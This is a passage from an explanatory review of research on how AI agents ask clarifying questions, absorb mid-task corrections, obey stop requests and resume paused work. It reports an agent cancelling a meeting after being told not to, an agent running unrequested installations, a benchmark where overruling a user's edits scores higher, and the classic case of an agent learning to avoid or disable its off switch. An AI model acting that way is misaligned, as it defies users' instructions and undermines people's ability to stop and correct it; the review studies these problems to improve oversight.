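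Success rates didn't track the number of questions asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The researchers suggest, cautiously, that Claude may have asked better questions. But in their examples, GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, including whether to use fiscal or calendar data for the first quarter, while Claude's were broader. The simulated user was also set up to answer a question with the missing detail, so better wording could have made little difference.

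Claude's eleven successes against three, on seven tasks, may only mean that it was better at this kind of office work. It asked nothing in 77 of its sessions, so questions may have had little to do with its successes. An answer also can't help much if the model can't do the rest of the task.

Pu and colleagues had a language model review agents' questions, and it found few problems with timing. It flagged a timing error in at most 4% of the runs that contained a question. It flagged poor targeting in 35% to 47% of them, and poor quality, most often several questions packed into one, in 45% to 97%. But the reviewer couldn't compare a run with one in which the same answer came sooner, so it could have missed much of any harm from delay.

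### Asking before the work or during it

The closest study to a replication is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 tasks were built from real software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client that had all the requirements. The agent succeeded only if its software passed every acceptance test.

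In the standard version, the agent had to ask all its questions before it wrote any code. In another version, it could alternate between asking questions and coding.

| Model | No questions | Questions throughout | Questions before coding only | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Both models did far better when they had to ask questions before coding. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30 tasks only with questions before coding, and seven only with questions throughout.

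Timing alone doesn't explain the difference, because agents in the flexible version could also have asked everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that replies arriving between edits left the agents unsure which of their earlier assumptions still held. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 59% on a separate test of how well it understood the requirements after asking throughout, and 72% after asking first. A deadline for questions may also have led the agents to ask some they would otherwise have put off. The two models were the cheapest of the nine in the study, and stronger ones might handle answers during the work better. Asking throughout still produced much better results than not asking.

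The deadline also had a drawback. When the nine models finished asking questions, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements had been fully disclosed, on average. Li and colleagues also examined the original conversations between clients and freelancers. Of the requirements missing from the first request, 69% came up in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest later. The records don't show when the freelancers started coding, but people evidently took a while to discover or mention some requirements.

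### Questions that come too early

If the accountant's agent asks about quarters before it has looked at anything, the answer may be on the first page of last year's report. She would then lose eight minutes to save the agent one action. A prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) guards against this by instructing the model not to ask about data that its tools can retrieve.

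*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction based on the user's effort. A question takes little effort if the user had the answer in mind from the start, such as the scope of a report. It takes a lot if the user would have to inspect code or search for the answer, which the agent should do itself. On the same scale, effort is also high when the agent asks nothing about a vague request and produces a wrong solution, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

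Claude's results without access to the database suggested that some gaps also can't be seen at the start. Trinh and colleagues call asking every question first a "degenerate strategy". In their test, lacking database access mattered least for contradictions, which often appear in the text of the instructions. An agent can therefore check the instructions for contradictions before its first action, but it usually has to look at the data to learn what is missing.

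This is compatible with the results from *SWE-Clar*, whose agents could read the supplied files before and between their questions but couldn't start building. Reading commits an agent to very little, so the best time to ask is often after a short look around and before the first step that depends on the answer. The accountant's agent could list the files, open last year's report and remove duplicate records, then ask about quarters before it calculated any totals. It would discover the missing regional records at about the same time, and could ask about those before it wrote any comparison between regions.

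The agent still has to notice that it needs to ask, and its confidence early in a task may be a poor signal. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares two ways for agents to use their own stated confidence. In one, the agent pauses to rethink whenever its confidence drops below a threshold. In the other, it finishes the task, then starts again if its confidence is too low. Checking at the end gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks tested.

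Neither method involves asking a person, and starting again doesn't help once the report has reached eleven managers. But the result suggests a problem for an agent that relies on a feeling of doubt to decide when to ask an early question, because the doubt may become informative only after the work is done. Looking for specific gaps, such as an undefined term, seems a safer way to decide.

### Training agents to ask sooner

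Some researchers train models to ask questions early. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses software tasks in which the model asks a simulated user its questions before it starts coding. The training rewards questions that a user can answer and that seek information affecting the task's success.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) penalises models for answering too soon. A model loses 2 points if it gives a final answer when it should still be asking, or if it is still asking on the last turn. It gains 1 point for a question that covers every item on a list of missing details and 0.8 points for one that covers only some, and loses 0.8 points for one that covers none. These exchanges are conversations, so a premature answer wastes only one reply. In a long task, an agent can commit itself through hundreds of actions without giving a final answer, so the penalty would have to apply to the first action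 that depends on a missing detail.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards each question for the information it gains. A model can't learn from that reward during practice runs where it never asks a question, so the method adds a bonus that depends on whether the model asked when the request was ambiguous.

Simply making agents ask at a set time doesn't solve the problem. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether agents that work for someone over many sessions ask about standing rules they will need later. When forced to ask one question per session, seven models asked regularly, but only 6% to 10% of their questions were about a rule they would need. Among the four models that asked to any real extent without being forced, 10% to 22% of questions were about such a rule.

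*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) instead uses a second model to check each action before the agent carries it out. This model can let the action go ahead, send the agent back to revise its plan, or pause the work and ask a person a question. Its training labels draw on hindsight, including how the recorded run continued and whether the agent recovered by itself. Hindsight helps with timing because the recording can show which action first depended on the missing detail. In the sales report, the second model would let the agent read and clean the records, then stop it before it calculates the first quarterly total.

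## What happens when a person changes the instructions while an agent is working?

If nothing stops the agent before it calculates the first quarterly total, the accountant may notice the mistake herself when she opens the draft and sees totals for January to March. She types "use fiscal quarters, not calendar ones", but by then the agent has built a spreadsheet, a chart and two paragraphs on the wrong months.

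Her message adds one line to the agent's context but doesn't change the spreadsheet, the chart or the date filter the agent set in the sales database. The agent has to work out which of these depend on the old definition and redo them, while the old instruction and its own earlier reasoning are still in its context.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's state in the same way. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world. They sort actions into four classes:

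| Class of action | In the sales report | After a change of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | Reading the sales records | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a spreadsheet | The agent deletes it |
| Compensable | Emailing the managers | The agent sends a correction, which eleven people have to read |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of the records | Nothing brings them back |

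Once the agent has acted, a better model can't avoid the consequences in the last two rows. But it can delay irreversible actions, so that the work done so far can still be undone if a correction comes late.

### Web tasks with a change partway through

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They rewrote each task's instructions in three ways, each with a problem that a later message from the user corrects. The first instructions leave out a detail (an addition), contain a mistake (a revision) or include an extra condition (a retraction).

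The researchers ran each agent on the first version to count its actions, then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through. For comparison, they scored the run without the message against the final instructions. The paper's counts give these success rates, without and with the message:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
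| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Most of the improvement came within about ten actions of the message. After an addition, Opus had solved roughly 50% of the tasks by the tenth action and 55% by the thirtieth.

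These gains don't show that interruptions are harmless, because the messages carried information the agent needed and was bound to do badly without. Measuring the harm from the interruption itself would require comparing these runs with an agent that had the right instructions from the start, a comparison Zou and colleagues don't report. Their counts do hint at some harm. Across the six models, 203 runs met the final instructions even though the agent never heard that a condition had been dropped, and 45 of those failed when the agent did get the message. Some of those failures may be chance, since agents vary from run to run.

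The messages affected how much text the models wrote more than how many actions they took. An addition to the instructions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but Haiku wrote 1,699 more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task, an increase of 44%. Sonnet wrote 22% more and Opus 8% more. Much of the extra text came on tasks that Haiku failed with or without the message, where it wrote 2,624 more tokens, compared with 331 more on tasks that it solved only with the message.

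In another test, each message supplied more of the missing information. Opus solved 5% of the tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek solved 5% with no messages, 12% with one and 21% with two, but gained nothing from the third. Mistral barely improved after the first.

The timing of the message mattered little for the two strongest models. Opus solved 47% of the tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. The effect looks much smaller than the decline Gulati and colleagues found on short tool-use tasks, perhaps because an agent can often correct a web form in two or three actions. Zou and colleagues also conclude that late messages hurt smaller models more. However, their results for Haiku match those for DeepSeek on every website at three of the four positions, and their results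 for Qwen match those for Mistral at one. This looks like a copying error, so the conclusion is unreliable.

In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It had opened the directions page, filled in the starting point and clicked "Go" when the user wrote that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in the city. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the difference between the walking and driving times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent replaced the text in the "From" field and had the site recalculate the route before answering.

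The user would have had trouble spotting the error, because the wrong answer was a plausible number of minutes. The accountant's agent could fail similarly by relabelling its chart "fiscal quarters" while the totals still cover January to March.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A message can also arrive while the model is still reasoning, before it has acted on anything. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a study first released in October 2025, cut models off at points between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Each kind of interruption produced its own failure:

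| Interruption | Failure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The software ends the reasoning and demands an answer | Reasoning leakage: the model goes on reasoning inside the answer, for example in code comments | Answers up to ten times as long |
| The user asks for a faster answer | Panic: the model drops its reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly | Accuracy down by up to 30% on hard problems |
| The user changes the problem | Self-doubt: the model questions the change and continues with the old version | Accuracy down by up to 60% for late changes |

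In one case of self-doubt, the user corrected the range of a score from "0 to y" to "1 to y". The model reread the original problem, found that it said 0, and went back and forth over which was right. When the change came 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors. Wu and colleagues added a few sentences, written as the model's own thoughts, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated self-doubt on easier mathematics but only reduced it on harder problems and programming.

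Larger models didn't always do better when told to hurry. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS panicked in 53% of cases, compared with 31% for the 20-billion-parameter version. An accountant who tells her agent to hurry may get a worse report.

Wu and colleagues also tried interrupting one model, Qwen3-8B, only at the end of a paragraph of reasoning. Its results on mathematics followed the same pattern as before, so waiting for a break didn't help the model the way it helps people.

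These failures may be rarer in everyday work with agents. Most of the experiments inserted text into the middle of the model's private reasoning, which the leading companies' interfaces don't allow, and they tested open models, mostly small ones. A coding agent usually receives a correction as an ordinary user message between steps. When Wu and colleagues tested a similar setup, the models did better than with a bare insertion, though slightly worse than with the added reassurance.

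### Is the interruption the problem, or the contradiction?

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) test models on the same tasks with and without changes to the requirements, a comparison missing from InterruptBench. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, spreads each of 125 tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, over a conversation in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Eight models got full marks on 58% to 64% of the tasks when a single message gave the final requirements, 29% to 45% in the mildest version of the conversation, and 18% to 26% in the harshest.

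Conversation length explains little of this drop. In a control where the first message stated the final task and the later ones only confirmed that nothing had changed, the average score was 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single message. Conversations of the same length with real changes scored 0.47. The harshest conversations are hardly typical, though. In a related set of tasks, they averaged 37 turns, and the user could give up to five wrong values for each requirement before giving the right one.

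New requirements seem to do much less damage when they don't contradict earlier ones. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models 30 web tasks in two versions, one with all the requirements at the start and one with some added along the way. When the requirements came in stages, scores rose in 32% of the pairs, fell in 28% and stayed the same in the rest, although the agents usually took more actions.

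*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same contrast with files. A simulated user edited the code that an agent was repairing. Up to three times per task, when the agent opened the relevant lines, the user changed about seven of them in a way that conflicted with the repair and sent a message about the change. Across nine models and 200 tasks, the share of problems solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average.

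| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.2% | 40.7% |

Small edits that didn't conflict with the repair changed the average by 0.1 points across the seven models tested. Messages without an edit also had little effect, ranging from a two-point drop to a three-point gain. The conflicting code caused the damage, and telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help it handle the conflict.

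In 63% of the runs that failed because of the edits, the user's code was still in effect at the end. Tan and colleagues treat this as a failure to notice or challenge the conflict, but real users usually intend their edits. If the accountant changes a formula in the spreadsheet, the agent is sensible to keep her version, and if it suspects a mistake, it should ask her. The score counted only whether the software passed its original tests, so an agent could score higher by overruling the user.

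The newest models still have trouble with changing instructions. On the full set of 181 *DynaRev* tasks, most of which replace one requirement with another or add more, Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in 36.5% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol in 28.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best of the five models, at 43.1%. A user also couldn't tell much from an agent's first reaction to a change about whether it would meet the new requirements. Claude reacted suitably to about 68% of the changes. It satisfied 68% of the new requirements after a suitable reaction and 63% after an unsuitable one.

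*DynaRev* delivers each change when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing its first search results. In a subset of the tasks, agents reached the first such stage 57% of the way through on average, close to the fixed 60% point that InterruptBench uses. But the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, and in half the tasks the models reached that stage at least 36 points apart. A message sent at 60% can therefore reach one agent before it has done any work the change affects and another when it is nearly finished.

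### Carry on, go back or start again?

With one of its models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, *DynaRev* also compares ways of handling a change:

| What the software does when the instructions change | Requirements met | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the message and carries on | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Merges all the instructions into one current version and carries on | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| Clears the agent's history but keeps the browser as it is | 64.8% | 53.6 |
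| Clears the history and resets the browser | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| Clears the history, resets the browser and merges the instructions | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Starting again did worst, partly because every agent was limited to 100 actions and a restart used some of them up. Merging the instructions did best, and the accountant can do that herself. Instead of sending only "fiscal, not calendar", she can resend the whole corrected request and tell the agent to keep any work that still fits.

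IntentFlux offers similar evidence for keeping a current list of requirements. When a separate model maintained the list, removing old requirements and the conclusions drawn from them, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfect list raised it to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single message. The old conversation was still in the context, so the agent could evidently go wrong even with the right list.

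Zhai and colleagues propose that the agent go back only as far as the new instruction requires. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the instruction, undoes or compensates for that action and everything the agent did after it, and then continues. They tested it on simulated tasks such as planning an event, and had another model grade the results from 1 to 5.

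| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Add it and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 137,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 | 117,000 |
| Know it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |

Going back to the first conflict was about as good as restarting and discarded far less work, though it used more computing. But the method searches for conflicts only among actions that the agent can't exactly undo. In the sales report example, if the agent hasn't emailed anyone yet, the method finds no conflict and leaves the calendar-quarter spreadsheet in place. The test didn't reveal this problem because every change in it contradicted a compensable action.

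A more complete method would track which results depend on which instruction. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own research agent, describes a task board that works this way. When the user changes something, the software marks the tasks that depended on it as invalid and keeps the rest. In the accountant's case, the agent would redo the totals, chart and text, but would not go through the duplicate records again.

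A correction should name the alternative. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an agent that was training other models and had settled on a strategy. The researchers copied its runs partway through and told the copies to switch to a specific alternative. Final scores rose on all three benchmarks, by up to 17 points. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it reaffirmed its strategy every time. A person who wants an agent to use fiscal quarters is therefore safer writing "use fiscal quarters" than "are you sure about the quarters?"

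### Three ways to deliver a message

How much a correction costs also depends on how the person's software delivers it.

| Delivery | When the model reads the message | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | After the software cuts off the running action | The unfinished action and the rest of the current run |
| Next step | After the running tool calls finish | A delay as long as those calls |
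| End of turn | After the agent finishes its current run | Everything the agent builds on the old instruction in the meantime |

Suppose the agent has 12 actions left, each taking 30 seconds. If it receives a correction at the next step, it works on the wrong quarters for at most 30 more seconds. Waiting until the end of the turn delays the correction by up to six minutes, and the agent then has to redo a finished report.

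Next-step delivery is the usual choice for corrections. The documentation for Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot describes it, and *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports the same design for a general-purpose assistant. OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), also checks for waiting messages before it finishes, so that a correction sent during the last step isn't lost. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends next-step delivery for most changes, because an interruption discards the rest of the turn and makes the agent work things out again. It also suggests telling the agent that it needn't restart, since it may otherwise throw away finished work.

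The delay depends on how the agent divides up its actions. If it sends each email with a separate tool call, a correction delivered at the next step can arrive after one more email. If it sends all eleven with a single script, the correction arrives after it has sent them all.

### Stops and half-finished actions

A stop meant to prevent harm can't wait for the agent's next step, because the running action may be the harmful one. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a text file and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. If the stop had waited in a queue, the software would have been installed by the time the agent read it.

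A stop also shouldn't depend on the model understanding it. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), an agent asked whether to cancel a meeting. The user began with "yes", then noticed the meeting was with an external partner and told the agent not to cancel it. The agent cancelled it anyway. A stop button avoids this risk if the harness acts on it directly, by blocking further tool calls and ending the programs the agent has started.

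Stopping an agent partway through its work can be difficult. A script may have started other programs that keep running after it ends, so OpenDev shuts down the whole group together. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) requires that no new tool or model request start after a stop. Joshi also built a harness and checked it against a list of 30 such requirements. It failed 14, including the one on stopping. Some equipment also can't safely halt midway through an action. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on devices, applies new instructions only at safe points between actions, so halting a moving machine would require a separate emergency control.

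If an immediate stop halts the script after six emails, the agent may not know which managers have the report, because the tool call never returned a result. If it runs the script again, six people get two copies. Joshi recommends recording each action that affects the outside world before it runs, and giving every tool call exactly one recorded outcome, even if that outcome is "not run". The agent can't tell from this record whether the seventh email was sent, but it can tell that it needs to check the sent folder before trying again. The order of operations also matters. If an agent replacing a file writes the new version before deleting the old one, a stop between the two steps leaves both versions rather than none.

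Stopping an agent can also affect what it learns, if developers train it on the interrupted runs. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. Because it loses reward each time, the robot may learn to stay inside even on dry days, and a more capable one might learn to disable the switch. The paper proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in how the robot acts, and keeping it out of the robot's estimate of the value of its own choices. Q-learning, a standard training method, already does this in the long run, because it values an action by the best choice available afterwards, not the one the person forced. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action actually taken, so it needs a small change.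 The proofs apply to idealised agents that keep exploring and learning from rewards. They don't establish that a language model trained on interrupted work would be indifferent to the accountant's stop button.

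## How well does an agent return to work it has set aside?

An agent preparing a sales report has cleaned most of the records by Friday afternoon, when it asks the accountant what to do about the northern region, whose March file is missing. She has already gone home. On Monday she gives the agent two other jobs in the same conversation before she notices the question and answers it. The agent then has to return to the report it set aside on Friday.

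### What survives on disk

| What the agent must recover | In the sales report | Where it is after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Fiscal quarters; totals for each store | In the context, in the accountant's messages |
| Decisions and their reasons | Two sales with the same receipt number count as one | In the context (the cleaned file shows the result but not the rule) |
| Partial progress | The cleaned records and a half-built spreadsheet | On disk |
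| Failed attempts and pending steps | The archive has no copy of the March file; the chart is still to do | In the context |
| Present condition of the files | Whether somebody has added the March file since Friday | On disk (the context describes Friday) |

Software can save a checkpoint, a copy of a job's state from which work can resume after a crash or a long wait. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which agents run businesses, has to save the exact messages the model would read next as well as the files, because logs and files can't be used to recreate those messages. *StateM* (2026) describes a harness that records which stage a job has reached and which checks remain. The harness can restore that record after a restart, but it can't recover work the agent never saved or take back an email that was already sent.

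How much an agent loses when its context is removed depends on the kind of work. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway and replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long. Across the twelve models they tried as summarisers, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5.

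In web research, success fell from 53% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came three-quarters through. In software repair it rose from 64% to 86%. The edited code was on disk, whereas most of the evidence from the research existed only in the context. Even with no history at all, an agent that picked up the edited code three-quarters of the way through solved 72% of the repairs, compared with 16% for one that started again from the original code. (Each run could use only as many actions as the original run had left. That limit makes restarting look worse than it would with more time, and it probably explains some of the other losses too.)

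### Two hundred tasks, with and without other work in between

*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of returning to unfinished work. It contains 200 programming tasks built from the problem reports and review comments of 19 Python projects. The agent receives each task as a series of requests that build on one another, followed by a request to finish and submit.

Each agent did every task twice, in separate sessions. In one session, it received the task's requests in a row. In the other, the researchers mixed in requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project. A typical mixed session had 22 requests, with 15 switches between tasks and three returns to the main task.

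The main task had the same requests, time limits and hidden tests in both sessions. Only the final code for that task counted. Each task had its own copy of the project's files, so work on one could not overwrite work on another, and every request named the folder to use. But all the requests went into one continuous conversation, and the agent got no reminder of where it had stopped.

| Model | Solved without switching | Solved with switching | Fall in points | Fall, other tasks nearby | Fall, other tasks elsewhere |
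|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
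| Average | 45.7% | 34.2% | 11.5 | 8.1 | 14.9 |

The agents succeeded about a quarter less often when they had to switch between tasks. Their scores without switching poorly predicted which agents would do best with it. For example, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were one point apart without switching and 8.5 points apart with it.

Each agent did each session only once, so chance could partly explain a fall of six points, or 12 tasks, for a single agent, but it is much less likely to explain why all seven fell. Two features of the design may have enlarged the fall. First, an agent could continue after a timeout at most three times per session, so longer sessions were more likely to end unfinished, which counted as a failure. Second, the researchers chose the main tasks partly by how earlier runs had gone. If that favoured tasks that suffered from switching, the fall on ordinary tasks would be smaller.

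The experiment also does not separate the effect of unfinished tasks from the effect of context length. A mixed session adds a lot of text to the context. A control session with the same amount of text from finished tasks would show whether the unfinished tasks do any additional harm.

### Does it matter where the other work is?

For 100 of the main tasks, the other tasks involved different files in at least one of the same source folders. For the remaining 100, the other tasks shared no source folder with the main task. Switching lowered performance by 8.1 points in the first group and 14.9 in the second, and the drop was larger in the second group for all seven agents. A manager might conclude that an agent should do related jobs together.

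This comparison doesn't show that the location of the interruption caused the difference, because the two groups contain different main tasks. Without switching, agents solved about as many tasks in each group (45% and 47%), so the second group wasn't simply harder. But its tasks might, for example, depend more on early requirements that leave no trace in the code, which would make any interruption more harmful. Agreement among the seven agents doesn't rule this out, since they all worked on the same tasks. To isolate the effect of location, researchers would have to run each main task twice, once with nearby interruptions and once with distant ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may leave useful knowledge of the code in the context, but they don't claim to have shown it.

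### Why the token counts don't give the price of resuming

According to the paper's table, a whole mixed session used 3 to 12 times as many tokens as an uninterrupted one, but that includes work on four other tasks. Chang and colleagues therefore also counted the tokens from just the stages in which an agent had returned to the main task. Those stages alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as an entire uninterrupted session.

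Even this narrower figure includes more than the work of resuming. The model rereads its context at every call, so the text of the other tasks is counted each time. In an average uninterrupted session, Claude Opus 5 made 65 calls of about 48,000 tokens each. In the resumed stages, it made 73 calls of about 73,000 tokens each. Most of the increase came from longer text per call, and the totals don't show how many of the extra calls the model used to work out where the task stood.

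### Two ways to lose the thread

In one task on Click, a Python library for command-line programs, the first request set a rule for converting default values and exempted simple yes/no options. A later request extended the rule to defaults that a function calculates. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash returned to the task after other work, it wrote the exemption into the new code but left it out of the old code. Its own checks passed, but it failed four of the seven hidden tests for the new behaviour. In the uninterrupted session, it had applied one exemption to both cases and passed all the tests.

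GPT-5.6 Sol made a different mistake on Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. It returned to the right folder and made the repair as planned. But when it was time to submit, it inspected the changes in all five folders and never produced a usable submission for the one task that counted. The accountant's agent could make a similar mistake if it finished the report correctly but attached a file from Monday morning's job to the email.

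### Selecting the history and keeping a record

Chang and colleagues built an add-on for OpenCode, a coding agent, to deal with both problems. Its first part assigns each new request to a task, then shows the model only the shared instructions and the earlier messages, actions and results that belong to that task. If it is less than 80% confident of the assignment, it shows everything.

The second part keeps a written record of each task's goal, constraints, progress, pending work, relevant files and unresolved doubts. The record distinguishes what the user required, what a tool showed and what the agent merely claimed.

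| Version, with switching | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode alone | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| With selected history | 42.5% (+11.0) | 46.5% (+3.5) |
| With selected history and a written record | 47.0% (+4.5) | 48.5% (+2.0) |

With both selection and the record, the agents did about as well with switching as without it, and their uninterrupted results hardly changed. The version without the record also included an instruction for the harness to preserve every task's requirements and progress when it shortened the conversation, so its gain isn't due to selection alone. The further gain from adding the record is much less certain, because it was nine tasks for one model and four for the other, in single runs. Nobody tested the record without selection.

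### Resuming from files, history or notes

Sometimes the original conversation is gone, or a different model takes over. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) stopped an agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs, either after its first edit, its first test result, or its first edit in response to a failed test. A second agent then continued from the same files, with either no other information, the full history, a free-form summary, or a form with fixed fields such as the changed files, the latest test result and the remaining doubts. All the models were open and fairly small, and the first agent always used Qwen.

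The results below give the share of repairs that passed and the median number of events (actions and tool results) in the second agent's run.

| Received with the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full history | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
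| Form | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Any kind of record reduced the number of events by between 20% and 59%, not counting the work of writing the notes. The gains in solved repairs were smaller, and for the summary and the form, only Devstral's were statistically reliable. The notes also protected finished work. The code was already correct at 61 of the stopping points, and Devstral broke it in 23% of cases when it had only the files, compared with under 2% when it had a summary.

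KC and Budathoki found that notes failed when they left out an exact test command or warning, or when the second agent trusted a wrong interpretation. In one repair, only the agent with the full history succeeded. The agent with the form was the only one to succeed in another repair, because the form listed the relevant test and recorded that the fix was incomplete.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) tests resumption outside software repair as well, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Interruptions reduced average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. In 11 of 18 settings, agents did better with a summary alone than with a summary plus the full list of earlier actions. The paper concludes that more context isn't automatically better. That is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence that less is better, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 18 flips about a quarter of the time.

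Other results suggest that the length of the history matters less than its quality and the space available. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), one model took over a repair from another and always kept the files the first had edited. When the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol took over from the weaker Luna, removing Luna's history raised success from 67.5% to 79.7%. When Luna took over from Sol, removing Sol's history lowered success from 81.0% to 75.4%. Claude models showed the same pattern. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured record with an equally long extract from the end of the conversation. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52% of tasks with the record, 45% with the extract and 58% with the full history. So a record is a good use of limited space, but an agent that still has its own history should generally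 keep the parts that belong to the task.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Cues help both people and agents resume work. Programmers in DeLine and Parnin's experiment finished more interrupted tasks when they had a record of their recent activity, and the agents in *Handoff Debt* needed fewer steps with one. Competing goals also interfere with both. The agent that checked five folders when it should have submitted one resembles a person whose newer goals displace the suspended one. People and agents make similar errors, too. People who typed a code in the middle of a sequence tended to repeat a step, and in *CompAct-Bench*, failed runs repeated finished work more often when the summary had left out something critical.

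A person's memory of a suspended goal fades by itself, but an agent loses information only when a harness shortens the context or a session ends, and the software's designer controls both. The add-on for OpenCode also removes competing tasks from the agent's view, which a person can't do with their own memory. A long pause is risky for an agent mainly because the world may have changed in the meantime.

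### What to write down before waiting

The failures above suggest what the accountant's agent should save to a file before it asks about the northern region, while the whole history is still in its context.

| Entry | In the sales report | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements in her words, with corrections | "Use fiscal quarters, not calendar ones"; totals for each store | A later step ignores an earlier rule, as in the Click task |
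| Decisions, their reasons and who made them | Hers: leave out closed stores. The agent's: a repeated receipt number means a duplicate | Reopening her choice, or treating the agent's guess as hers |
| Actions outside the files, with proof | No emails sent | Sending the report twice |
| Finished work and how the agent checked it | Other regions cleaned; row counts match the originals | Repeating work |
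| Doubts and dead ends | The western returns look low, cause unknown; the archive has no March file | Turning a suspicion into a finding, or searching the archive again |
| The open question and the steps that depend on it | Leave out the north or wait? The regional comparison and chart depend on this | Continuing on the wrong assumption |
| Files used and when they last changed | Eleven sales files, newest from Thursday | Working from outdated data |

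Anthropic has used files like these for long programming jobs. The conference site AI Engineer (2026) describes a list of features, markers for which features pass their tests, and a progress file that each new session reads first. The team kept the feature list in a strict data format because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text.

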